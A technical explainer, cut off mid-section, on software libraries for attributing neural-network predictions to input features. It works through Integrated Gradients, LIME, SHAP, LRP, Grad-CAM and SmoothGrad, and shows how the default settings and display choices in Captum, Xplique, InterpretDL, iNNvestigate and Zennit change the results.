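# Software toolkits for explaining neural networks: how they are built, whether their results can be reproduced, and how explanations are evaluated

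## What an explanation library computes

Explanation libraries are open-source packages that take a trained neural network and one of its predictions and return a score for each part of the input. For an image classifier, the scores belong to pixels, and the software usually draws them as a heatmap over the picture. For a text classifier, they belong to words. Engineers use the scores to debug networks and to check whether a correct answer rests on sensible evidence. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an early example in which a classifier separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The scores for one prediction highlighted words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

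Most of the algorithms in these libraries date from 2016 and 2017 and are still standard. The current documentation of Captum, an open-source library published by Facebook, describes nearly all of the methods below.

### The network, the gradient and the attribution

An explanation library treats a trained network as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the input features, and returns one score for each possible answer. The user picks one score to explain, usually the highest, and f(x) below means that single score.

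The gradient of f at x is a list of n partial derivatives. The entry ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Deep learning frameworks compute the gradient by backpropagation. A forward pass produces the output, and a backward pass then uses the chain rule to multiply derivatives layer by layer from the output to the input. One backward pass yields all n entries, so computing the gradient takes little computation even for large inputs.

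An attribution is a list of n numbers, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to the chosen output. An algorithm that produces attributions is called an explanation method. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, writes an explanation method as a function from ℝⁿ to ℝⁿ, because the attribution has the same shape as the input. The attribution for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers.

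The word "contributed" has no single mathematical meaning, and the methods differ because they give it different ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the field and conclude that every such method depends on assumptions, which studies ought to report next to the heatmap. A network with two features is enough to see this:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

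ReLU(z), the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, is the larger of z and 0. The output of f rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1. Either feature alone is enough to produce this output, since f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) are also 1, while f(0, 0) is 0. The function extends a one-feature example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017).

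### Gradient times input

The gradient alone is a poor measure of contribution, and a linear model is enough to show why. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, take a formula for an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which is useful for deciding where the next dollar should go. But if the investor put 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, then 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars came from the first. Multiplying each partial derivative by the value of its feature recovers that split:

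attributionᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is gradient times input. It costs one forward and one backward pass.

This method fails on the two-feature network. At (1, 1) the quantity inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU returns 0, and small changes to x₁ or x₂ leave it there. Both partial derivatives are zero and the attribution is (0, 0), although the output is 1 and would drop to 0 if both features went to zero. This is called saturation. The output has reached a plateau, where the slope doesn't show how the features raised it to that level. Sundararajan and colleagues treat this failure as disqualifying. They require that when an input differs from a reference input in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature receives a nonzero attribution.

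### Integrated Gradients: completeness and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients as the remedy. The user supplies a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance that each feature travelled:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

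With the baseline (0, 0), the line to (1, 1) consists of the points (α, α). The gradient is (1, 1) up to α = ½ and (0, 0) after that. Its average is 0.5 for each feature, so the attribution is (0.5, 0.5).

These two numbers sum to 1, which equals f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). This illustrates completeness, the property that attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Integrated Gradients has this property on any network that is differentiable almost everywhere. To prove it, let g(α) be the output at the point a fraction α of the way from x′ to x. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′) on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

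Software replaces the integral with a sum over m points, which takes m gradient evaluations. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral within 5% in most of their applications, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with the change in output, and to raise m if the two do not match. The two-feature network is slightly harder to approximate because of its kink. With 20 steps, their summation formula gives 0.45 per feature, for a total of 0.9 instead of 1. With 300 steps, it gives about 0.497 per feature.

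If only the baseline changes, to (1, 0), the attribution becomes (0, 0). The line to (1, 1) consists of the points (1, α), where the features sum to at least 1, so the gradient is zero all the way (at the kink, software sets the slope of the ReLU to 0). Completeness still holds, because f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) is also 0. Both attributions are correct, because the two features share the credit for the output relative to an input where both are missing, but adding x₂ to an input that already has x₁ changes nothing.

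The choice of baseline is less clear for images. Alber ran Integrated Gradients on one picture with baselines from black through grey to white. The heatmaps varied significantly, even though none of these baselines contains useful information. Part of the reason is that the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for a black pixel under a black baseline. That pixel therefore gets zero attribution, however much the network's output depends on it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with no signal and an output near zero. This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, since an image of random noise would also qualify.

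### Occlusion, LIME and SHAP values

Some methods do without gradients and simply remove parts of the input. Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a fixed value such as zero and records the change in output:

attributionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced)

At (1, 1), occluding one feature at a time also gives (0, 0), but for a different reason than the gradient does. Setting x₁ to zero is a large step, well off any local plateau, but x₂ still keeps the output at 1. Occluding both features together lowers the output by 1. The result therefore depends on how much the user removes at a time. Ancona and colleagues saw the same effect on a photograph, where the attributions focused on the main subject only when the occluded patches were larger.

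No scores a and b for the two features can match every removal, because they would have to satisfy a = 0, b = 0 and a + b = 1. A single number per feature cannot capture interactions between features. More generally, Ancona and colleagues prove that attributions from gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and two other methods match the effect of removing every possible subset of features only if the model behaves linearly.

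LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many random combinations of features and fits a simple model to the results. For an image it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into segments of similar pixels.
2. Draw N random masks z, each a list of ones and zeros that marks every segment as present or greyed out.
3. Run the network on each masked image and record the output f(z).
4. Weight each sample by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two and the user sets the width σ.
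5. Fit a linear model g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … that minimises the weighted squared error Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², with a limit or penalty on its complexity.

The weights w₁, w₂ and so on are the attribution, and every pixel in a segment receives the weight of its segment.

The two-feature network has only four masks, so it needs no random sampling. Without a penalty and with a very large σ, all four masks count equally and the fit gives 0.5 per feature. With σ = 1 it gives about 0.27, and with σ = 0.5 about 0.02, because the mask (0, 0), the only one that changes the output, then gets almost no weight. A library's default σ therefore affects the explanation a user gets. On real inputs, the random choice of masks adds further variation, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines as a source of uncertainty in LIME.

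SHAP values apply the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, to features. The calculation starts with all features absent, adds them one at a time in some order, and credits each with the change in output when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the two-feature network, with zero representing an absent feature, whichever feature comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the average is (0.5, 0.5). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the output with some features absent as an expected value over the values those features might have taken. They also show that LIME's regression returns Shapley values under one particular weighting of the masks, and call this method Kernel SHAP. SHAP values satisfy completeness, as Integrated Gradients does, but the two can split the same total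 differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0) and the Shapley value gives (0.5, 0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed the example, concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

The costs are very different:

| Method | What it evaluates | Evaluations per explanation | Attribution at (1, 1), with 0 for "absent" |
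|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | gradient | 1 | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | gradient | one per step, often 20 to 300 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Occlusion | output | one per feature or patch, plus one for the intact input | (0, 0) |
| LIME | output | one per mask, often 1,000 or more | between 0 and 0.5 each, depending on σ |
| Exact Shapley values | output | 2ⁿ for n features | (0.5, 0.5) |

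For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Alber counts 32 evaluations for Integrated Gradients, 3,136 for occlusion and 1,000 for LIME. The occlusion figure assumes patches 4 pixels wide, but the code printed in the same chapter uses patches of 8 pixels, which would need 784 evaluations. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact Shapley values at about 20 features, far fewer than an image has, so libraries sample orders or masks instead.

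### Methods that replace the backward pass

The methods described so far call the network as a function, so the library doesn't need to know which layers the network contains. Occlusion and LIME need only the outputs, so they work on any classifier, including ones that are not neural networks. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also need the gradient, which the framework supplies.

Propagation-based methods keep the layer-by-layer route of the backward pass but change the calculation at some or all of the layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for instance, passes the output score backwards using propagation rules, which are formulas that divide a layer's score among its inputs. DeepLIFT uses differences from a baseline instead of derivatives. These methods are fast because they need only one or a few passes, and some researchers prefer the resulting heatmaps, but they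 require more complicated software. The library has to split the network into parts and find the right formula for every layer, and a new type of layer may need new code. Alber warns that two ways of splitting the same network can lead to different results under the same method.

Guided backpropagation is about the simplest case. Wherever the forward pass contains a ReLU, the method applies a second ReLU to the values travelling backwards, so that negative values become zero. To see what this can do, write the two-feature network in another way:

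f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

This network has the same output as the original for every input. Its gradient at (1, 1) is also the same, (0, 0), because the direct route from each feature contributes 1 and the route through the ReLU contributes −1. Guided backpropagation sets the negative part to zero, so it returns (1, 1) for this network but (0, 0) for the original, even though both compute the same function.

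Sundararajan and colleagues call the missing property implementation invariance, and they construct two equivalent networks for which LRP and DeepLIFT also give different attributions. Gradients have this property, and so does Integrated Gradients, which is computed from them. Whether its absence is a defect depends on whether the user wants to explain the network's input-output behaviour or the particular arrangement of layers that produces it. Either way, it is a practical problem for a library, because changing a network's code can alter the attributions even when every prediction stays the same.

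### Two separate ways to be wrong

The software that produces a heatmap may not compute the method it names. The code that Alber prints for Integrated Gradients adds up 32 gradients and multiplies by the distance from the baseline, but it never divides by 32. On the two-feature network it would return (16, 16) instead of (0.5, 0.5). The error would not show in a heatmap, because plotting code normally rescales the values. Adding up the attributions exposes it, because the total is 32 and the output changed by 1. LIME has no such check. In Alber's version, a comment describes an L1 regression, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, but the next line fits a ridge regression, which does not. The program by Ribeiro and colleagues, also called LIME, first selects a small number of features with an L1 penalty and then fits the weights.

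The other worry is that a method's output may be computed correctly and still not describe the model. Gradient times input, implemented without bugs, returns (0, 0) at (1, 1), which wrongly suggests that neither feature matters to the network. This error is easy to spot in a network with two features. In a network with millions of weights, a strange heatmap may mean that the model has learned something strange or that the method has misrepresented it, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of reliably told these apart. They relied instead on axioms such as completeness. Other researchers have built evaluation metrics, many of which remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. These metrics are also software, and the user has to choose a value to replace the removed features. Removing one feature at a time from (1,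 1) would make the scores (0.5, 0.5) look wrong.

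## Captum and other general-purpose libraries

Captum is a general-purpose library for explaining PyTorch models. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) write in *Captum* that they built it because earlier collections of explanation methods, such as DeepExplain, Alibi and InterpretML, supported PyTorch poorly. Captum is still under active development. piwheels' *captum* page dates the first release to September 2019 and the latest, version 0.9.0, to April 2026, with about one release a year since 2022.

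### One call, step by step

Explaining a prediction in Captum takes two lines of code. The first wraps the network's forward function in an object for the chosen method, for example `IntegratedGradients(model)`. The second calls that object's `attribute` function with the inputs, the baselines and a target, which is the index of the output to explain. Users can also wrap a function they write themselves, such as one that returns the difference between two class scores, to explain that difference.

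Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the introduction that comes with the package, uses a network small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs and three hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(−4x₁ − 3x₂ − 2x₃)
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₃)
h₃ = ReLU(2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₃)

The first output is 1 − 3h₁ − 2h₂ − h₃. For the input (0.296, 0.517, 0.252), only h₃ is active, and the output is about −2.149. At a baseline of zeros the output is 1. Captum's code for Integrated Gradients then does the following:

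1. It checks that the input and baseline have compatible shapes. If the user gave no baseline, it uses zero.
2. It picks 50 points on the line from the baseline to the input, each with a weight. The default is Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces the points unevenly to integrate smooth functions accurately.
3. It stacks the 50 intermediate inputs into one batch and repeats the target 50 times to match.
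4. It runs the batch forward and backward through the network to get the gradient of the target output at every point. In this example the gradient is (−2, −3, −4) each time, because h₃ is the only active neuron along the whole line.
5. It multiplies each gradient by its weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1, so this gives an average.
6. It multiplies the average by the input minus the baseline and returns (−0.592, −1.550, −1.007).

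The user can also ask for the convergence delta, the amount by which the attributions miss completeness. Here it is about 0.0000002, because the gradient is constant along the line. On the two-feature network used earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the same default settings at the input (2, 1) give roughly (0.69, 0.35), while the exact answer is (0.67, 0.33). The delta is then about 0.04. Captum returns the delta only if the user sets an option, so someone who accepts all the defaults can get a bad approximation without knowing it.

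Step 6 is optional too. With `multiply_by_inputs` switched off, the call returns the average gradient, (−2, −3, −4), and the most important feature is now x₃ instead of x₂. Kokhlikyan and colleagues call the result with the multiplication global, because it measures effects relative to a baseline, and the result without it local, because it measures the effect of small changes. Both are legitimate, but they are returned as tensors (arrays of numbers) of the same shape, with nothing to show which is which. This is a general drawback of a common interface. It makes switching between methods easy, as Kokhlikyan and colleagues point out, but the numbers before and after the switch may not measure the same thing.

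### Memory and batches

Step 3 can use a lot of memory. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with 2,990 steps on one image of 224 by 224 pixels. At 32 bits per number, the copies alone take about 1.8 gigabytes, and the intermediate results of each layer need far more. To avoid running out of memory, Captum can split the batch into chunks, run them one after another and add up the results, but only if the user sets `internal_batch_size`.

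Methods that remove features can instead leave most of the processor idle, because each altered input needs only a forward pass and a single input may be small. To use more of the processor, Captum can put several altered inputs into one batch, and it can spread batches over several graphics processors. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that going from one processor to eight cut the running time of Integrated Gradients from 41.6 to 15.1 seconds, and that of feature ablation, a close relative of occlusion, from 140.4 to 22.0 seconds.

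Chunking shouldn't change the attributions, but it can if the network is still in training mode. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, then rescales each input using the average of the others in its batch, which here are other points on the same line. The example in Captum's introduction avoids this by switching the network to evaluation mode first.

### Hooks

The framework itself computes gradients with respect to the input. To read or change values inside a network without rewriting it, libraries use hooks, which are functions attached to a layer that run during the forward or backward pass.

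TorchCAM, another PyTorch library, uses hooks to read values from a network. It attaches a forward hook to a chosen layer, and PyTorch runs this hook whenever the layer produces an output. The forward hook then attaches a second hook to that output, which stores the output's gradient during the backward pass.

A hook on the backward pass can also return a new gradient, which PyTorch then uses to compute the gradients for all earlier layers. In a tutorial by DigitalOcean, a cloud computing company, a is a list of five numbers, b = 2a, and c is the mean of b. The gradient of c is 0.2 for each entry of b and 0.4 for each entry of a. If a hook on b doubles the gradient, PyTorch computes 0.8 for each entry of a, although the function hasn't changed.

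Guided backpropagation needs little more than such a hook at every ReLU. But the hook has to attach to a layer, and many programmers write ReLU as a plain function call in the forward code instead. The hook can't modify the gradient at those calls, so the result is a mixture of guided backpropagation and the plain gradient.

### Layers, neurons and Grad-CAM

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* sorts the library's methods into three groups. Primary attribution scores each input feature's contribution to the output. Layer attribution does the same for each neuron in a hidden layer, and neuron attribution scores each input feature's effect on one hidden neuron.

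The second input in Captum's introduction shows why the last two are useful. Integrated Gradients returns (0, −0.222, −5.199) for it. The value for x₁ is zero because h₂ and h₃ are both active, and x₁ raises the output by 2x₁ through h₂ and lowers it by 2x₁ through h₃. The zero is correct for the net effect on the output, but it doesn't show the two separate effects.

Layer conductance, an extension of Integrated Gradients to hidden layers, assigns the three hidden neurons attributions of (0, −0.349, −4.964). Neuron conductance then splits one neuron's share among the inputs. For h₂ it returns (1.336, 0, −1.681), which shows the missing effect of x₁. (The introduction calls this "the first neuron", but the code selects index 1, which is the second in Python, and only h₂ fits the numbers.) According to Captum's *Neuron Attribution* page, users can also select several neurons by passing a function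 of them, such as their sum.

These layer scores are less accurate than the input attributions. They add up to −5.313, while the output changes by −5.421, so the delta is 0.108, or 2%. Integrated Gradients was accurate to about six decimal places on the same input and network, so a step count that is enough for one method can be too low for another.

Grad-CAM is the best-known layer method for images. It usually works on the last convolutional layer, which consists of many channels, each a small grid of activations that still roughly matches the layout of the picture. With Aₖ(i, j) as the activation of channel k at position (i, j), Grad-CAM computes

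wₖ = the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j) over all positions
score(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i, j)

Captum's source code gives a Grad-CAM example in which the image has 32 by 32 pixels and the layer has 50 channels of 8 by 8. Grad-CAM produces a single 8 by 8 grid of scores, which the user enlarges to the size of the image. Each score then covers a block of 4 by 4 pixels, so the heatmap can't locate anything smaller, however smooth it looks after enlargement.

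The original Grad-CAM algorithm ends with a ReLU that removes negative scores. Captum's code omits this step by default to give users more flexibility, and a comment in the code explains how to switch it on. *Algorithm Descriptions* still lists the ReLU as part of the method, so a researcher who reads only that page will think that none of the scores are negative. "Grad-CAM, computed with Captum" is therefore an incomplete description of an experiment unless it also gives the `relu_attributions` setting.

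### SmoothGrad and the noise tunnel

Gradients of image classifiers often look grainy, because the slope can change sharply between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input several times and averages the attributions:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σₖ A(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Captum has a wrapper called the noise tunnel, which takes any explanation method, such as Integrated Gradients, and runs it on noisy copies of the input. It can return the mean of the attributions (SmoothGrad), the mean of their squares (SmoothGrad squared) or their variance (VarGrad). The choice matters a great deal for features whose attributions change with the noise. If a pixel gets +1 for half of the noisy copies and −1 for the other half, SmoothGrad returns 0 and the other two return 1. If the pixel always gets +1, SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad squared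 return 1 and VarGrad returns 0.

Captum's introduction applies the noise tunnel to the first input above, with four samples and σ = 0.02. The attributions change from (−0.592, −1.550, −1.007) to (−0.457, −1.549, −1.089). The score for x₁ changes by 23%, far more than such weak noise could cause if the gradient stayed the same. The likely cause is h₂, which is active only when x₃ exceeds x₁. In the original input, x₃ is just 0.044 smaller than x₁, so the noise probably switched h₂ on in one of the four copies, giving x₁ a score of zero in that copy. The smoothed attribution describes a neighbourhood of the input, so it includes that copy's score.

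SmoothGrad loses completeness even when the method inside it has that property, and the convergence deltas don't show this. Captum computes the deltas for the noisy copies, and each copy's attributions do sum to the difference between its output and the baseline's, so all the deltas are below 0.000001. But the averaged attributions sum to −3.096, while the output at the original input differs from the baseline's by −3.149.

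Repeating such a result exactly takes care. The introduction begins by fixing the random seeds, but according to a comment in the noise tunnel's code, the noise function is "very difficult" to make deterministic.

### What the defaults decide

Other general-purpose libraries include SHAP, IBM's AIX360 and Salesforce's OmniXAI. Xplique, Alibi and InterpretDL are useful to compare with Captum because they share methods with it but differ in some settings.

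*Xplique A Deep Learning Explainability Toolbox* (Fel, Hervier and colleagues, 2022) describes a library built mainly for TensorFlow, Google's deep learning framework. The library has more than 14 attribution methods for images, tables and time series. It can also generate images that strongly activate a chosen neuron and test whether a network uses concepts that a person has defined by example. Xplique contains several metrics for scoring attributions, while Captum has two, infidelity and maximum sensitivity. Captum accepts any data that the user can supply as a numerical tensor with the examples along the first dimension, and its *Utilities* page describes an adapter for models that take other inputs, such as raw text. Captum also offers concept tests and methods that trace a prediction to training examples.

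Alibi, a library by the company Seldon, implements Integrated Gradients for TensorFlow and Keras models. InterpretDL is a library for Baidu's PaddlePaddle framework. The table gives the settings from each library's code or documentation. Xplique's step count, baseline, sample count and noise level come from its usage examples.

| Library | Framework | Method | Steps or samples | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
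| Captum | PyTorch | Integrated Gradients | 50, Gauss–Legendre | baseline 0, all steps in one batch |
| Alibi | TensorFlow, Keras | Integrated Gradients | 50, Gauss–Legendre | batches of 100 |
| Xplique | mainly TensorFlow | Integrated Gradients | 50, trapezoidal rule | baseline 0 |
| Captum | PyTorch | SmoothGrad | 5 | σ = 1.0 |
| Xplique | mainly TensorFlow | SmoothGrad | 50 | σ = 0.15 |
| InterpretDL | PaddlePaddle | SmoothGrad | 50 | σ = 0.1 × the input range |

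The libraries compute Integrated Gradients in nearly the same way. Seldon's *integrated gradients* page and Captum's code give the same step count and the same rule for approximating the integral, while Xplique's *integrated gradients* page recommends the trapezoidal rule as more accurate than a left Riemann sum.

A shared baseline of 0 guarantees less agreement than it appears to, because the meaning of 0 depends on how the user has prepared the data. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, zero is black. Many pretrained networks expect images from which the user has subtracted the average colour of the training set, and then zero is a greyish tone. The same line of code therefore gives no attribution to black pixels in the first case and none to greyish pixels in the second. In a table of medical records, zero may be an impossible value, such as a blood pressure of 0.

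Default settings for SmoothGrad differ widely between libraries. Captum's default σ is an absolute value of 1.0. For pixel values between 0 and 1, that equals the entire range, so the noise mostly obscures the image. InterpretDL would use a tenth of that, and Xplique's documentation has recommended about 20% of the range. Captum's default makes more sense for images normalized in the usual way for ImageNet networks, which includes dividing by roughly 0.23. This expands the range to about 4.4, so a σ of 1.0 is about 23% of it. The default is therefore reasonable for normalized images but very bad for unnormalized ones, and the code has no way to detect which it has received. Captum also draws only 5 samples where InterpretDL draws 50, which leaves about three times as much random error in the average.

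Captum has no default target, so the user has to name the output to explain unless the network has only one. InterpretDL picks the most likely label if the user gives none. This is convenient, but when the prediction is wrong, the user does not see an explanation for the correct label. Alber examines a handwritten 3 that a network read as a 2. The heatmaps for the output "2" mark the top and left strokes as evidence for a 2, and those for the output "3" mark the left stroke as evidence against a 3.

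InterpretDL's SmoothGrad also explains the probability of a class by default, where Alber removes the final softmax layer and explains the raw score. For two classes with scores z₁ and z₂, and p as the probability of the first,

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂(z₁ − z₂)/∂xᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a noisy copy with p = 0.5 counts about 25 times as much in the average as one with p = 0.99. Using raw scores instead of probabilities removes this weighting.

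### From attributions to a picture

Alber demonstrates the effect of such settings on a single photograph. Besides the Integrated Gradients baselines discussed earlier, he varies SmoothGrad's noise from low to high and compares two ways of making the scores positive, taking absolute values and squaring. Both choices change the heatmap substantially. Squaring, for example, reduces a region with a tenth of the maximum score to a hundredth, so it fades from view. The demonstration shows that the effect exists, but a visual comparison on one image can't establish how large it usually is. Alber adds that no clear metric exists for choosing the settings, and that experts who judge by eye may favour heatmaps that confirm what they already believe.

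The software that draws the heatmap makes further choices. Captum's display function for images works in three stages.

A colour image has three attributions per pixel, and the function pools them by adding. If one pixel has attributions (5, −4, 0) and another has (1, 1, 0), the sums are 1 and 2, so the second pixel looks twice as important. Some other programs use the Euclidean length of the three values instead, which gives about 6.4 and 1.4 and reverses the order.

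Captum's display function shows the absolute value of attributions by default, so evidence against a class appears in the same blue as evidence for it. Captum's Grad-CAM also omits the ReLU by default. With both defaults, a region that lowers the score for "dog" can light up in the heatmap for "dog" as strongly as the dog itself. Seldon's Alibi also displays absolute values by default, since its display function has the same name and settings.

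**Colour scale.** The function divides all scores by a threshold and shows any score above it at full colour. It sets the threshold so that the scores above it make up at most 2% of the total attribution. This protects against a few slightly extreme pixels but not against one very large value. If one pixel has a score of 50 and a hundred others have 0.5 each, that pixel holds half of the total, so the threshold is 50. The function then draws the others at 1% of full intensity, which makes them practically invisible although they hold the other half.

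The position of zero on the colour scale also matters. Zennit is a PyTorch library for propagation-based methods, and its *Visualizing Results* page notes that normalisation can greatly change how readable a heatmap is. By default, Zennit maps the lowest score to the bottom of the colour scale and the highest to the top. If scores run from −1 to 3, zero falls a quarter of the way up, so a pixel that contributes nothing gets a colour that looks negative. A symmetric scale from −3 to 3 keeps zero in the middle.

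Captum rescales attributions using a threshold computed separately for each image, so two heatmaps can look equally intense even when the attributions behind one are a thousand times smaller. It prints a warning only if the threshold is below 0.00001. The colour bar, which is off by default, doesn't show the difference because it displays the rescaled values and runs to 1 for every image.

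## iNNvestigate and Zennit: propagation rules as software

The result of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) depends on which formula the software applies to each layer, so two libraries that use different formulas can return different heatmaps for the same prediction. iNNvestigate implements LRP for Keras, the high-level interface to TensorFlow. Zennit implements it for PyTorch, with a different design.

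### How LRP divides the score

LRP begins with the output score that the user wants to explain and calls it relevance. It then moves backwards through the network and divides each neuron's relevance among that neuron's inputs, until it reaches the input features. Suppose a neuron has inputs aᵢ, weights wᵢ and a bias b, so it computes z = b + Σ aᵢwᵢ before its activation function. Under the simplest rule, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to z:

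Rᵢ = (aᵢwᵢ / z) · R

If an input feeds several neurons, it receives relevance from each of them and LRP adds up the amounts.

Suppose a neuron has inputs (1, 2), weights (3, −1), no bias and relevance 1. The inputs contribute 3 and −2 to z = 1, so their relevance is (3, −2). These sum to 1, so the layer passes on as much relevance as it received, which is called the conservation principle. It resembles completeness, except that LRP has no baseline.

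The simplest rule produces very large relevance values when contributions nearly cancel. With weights (3, −1.49), z is only 0.02 and the relevance becomes (150, −149). The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero by a small number ε. With ε = 0.25, the relevance falls to about (11.1, −11.0). But some relevance is lost. With the original weights, the same ε gives (2.4, −1.6), which sums to 0.8.

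The z-plus rule ignores negative weights. The gamma rule lies in between, because it multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves negative ones unchanged. In the table, w⁺ is w if w is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Share of the relevance for input i (no bias) | Relevance of the two inputs |
|---|---|---|
| epsilon, ε near 0 | aᵢwᵢ / (z + ε·sign(z)) | (3, −2) |
| epsilon, ε = 0.25 | same | (2.4, −1.6) |
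| gamma, γ = 1 | aᵢ(wᵢ + γwᵢ⁺) / Σₖ aₖ(wₖ + γwₖ⁺) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| gamma, γ = 10 | same | (1.06, −0.06) |
| z-plus | aᵢwᵢ⁺ / Σₖ aₖwₖ⁺ | (1, 0) |

The z-plus result doesn't show that the second input lowered z. If a network's activations are all positive or zero and it uses z-plus in every layer, a positive score never produces negative relevance, so the heatmap can't show evidence against a class. The epsilon rule does show such evidence, but Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Software for dataset-wide XAI* that the simplest rule is equivalent to gradient times input, which tends to be noisy in deep networks. Researchers therefore usually mix rules, for example epsilon near the output and gamma or z-plus in the convolutional layers.

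Another common choice, the alpha-beta rule, distributes positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β. With α = 2 and β = 1, it gives (2, −1) in the example. Anders and colleagues print a formula that subtracts the β term, but they also require α + β = 1 and list α = 2, β = −1 as common values. Putting those values into their formula gives (2, 1), which sums to 3 instead of 1. With the subtraction, the condition has to be α − β = 1.

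### iNNvestigate: conditions and mappings

Alber, the lead developer of iNNvestigate, observes that all propagation-based methods share most of their code. They all have to split the network into parts and carry values backwards through them. iNNvestigate puts this work into a common backend, which treats the network as a graph with one node per layer. It works as follows:

1. Sort the layers so that each comes after the layers whose outputs it uses.
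2. Go through them in reverse, starting with the output score.
3. If a layer's output went to several later layers, add up the values that come back from them.
4. Apply the backward mapping registered for this layer. If there is none, use the ordinary gradient.
5. Return the values that arrive at the input.

To implement a new method, a programmer only has to write conditions, which select layers, and mappings, which are the formulas applied to those layers.

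Guided Backprop needs one such pair. The condition selects layers that contain a ReLU, and the mapping applies an extra ReLU to the backward values before continuing with the ordinary gradient. All other layers keep the default. Alber's LRP example has two pairs, one assigning the epsilon rule to fully connected layers and the other assigning the alpha-beta rule (α = 1, β = 0) to convolutional layers.

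The library checks the conditions after the user has built the network, so the conditions can also depend on a layer's position. The alternative is to attach a mapping to each layer type before building the network. Alber finds this easier to program but less flexible, because the network's code then depends on the explanation method. Working on a finished network also lets several methods share a forward pass and lets the library merge layers first.

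Writing the mappings themselves can be tedious. Alber's first version of z-plus handles only two-dimensional convolutions, and he needs a second version for fully connected layers. The remedy is to write the rule as a modified gradient. For the example neuron, the steps are:

1. Copy the layer without its activation function and set negative weights to zero, which leaves (3, 0).
2. Run the copy on the inputs (1, 2). The result is 3.
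3. Divide the incoming relevance by this result, which gives 1/3.
4. Send 1/3 backwards through the copy with the framework's own gradient function. Multiplying by the weights gives (1, 0).
5. Multiply by the inputs, which gives (1, 0) again.

Steps 2 and 4 use operations the framework already provides for every layer with weights, so the same few lines of code also work for one-dimensional and three-dimensional convolutions.

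This approach is also fast. Alber compared iNNvestigate with the LRP Toolbox, an earlier package whose fast version uses the Caffe framework. He ran three methods on 512 images with VGG16, a standard image classifier, and averaged ten repetitions. iNNvestigate was up to 29 times faster when both ran on the same processor. It was up to 510 times faster when it ran on a graphics card and the Toolbox ran on an ordinary processor, though much of that difference is due to the hardware. iNNvestigate took up to three times as long to set up, but its faster processing recovered that time after a few images.

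Both packages depended on frameworks that later changed. Caffe reached the end of its life in 2018, and Anders and colleagues report that the LRP Toolbox is no longer actively maintained. TensorFlow 1 built a graph of operations before running it, while TensorFlow 2, released in 2019, runs operations immediately by default. Alber's examples use the older style, with calls to `tf.gradients` and `sess.run`, so they need TensorFlow 2's compatibility mode or a rewrite. iNNvestigate has fared better than some of its contemporaries. In their 2026 comparison, Anders and colleagues credit it with a full set of automated tests, but list DeepExplain, another TensorFlow library, as unmaintained since August 2020.

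Zennit's five authors also write that custom rules take significant effort in iNNvestigate, although Alber presents easy customisation as one of its main strengths. Neither side is neutral, but three of the five also worked on iNNvestigate, so they know it well.

### Zennit: hooks, composites and canonizers

Zennit has no backend for walking through the graph. It uses PyTorch's backward pass and replaces the values that travel along it, with the help of hooks. For each layer that has a rule, this happens in four steps:

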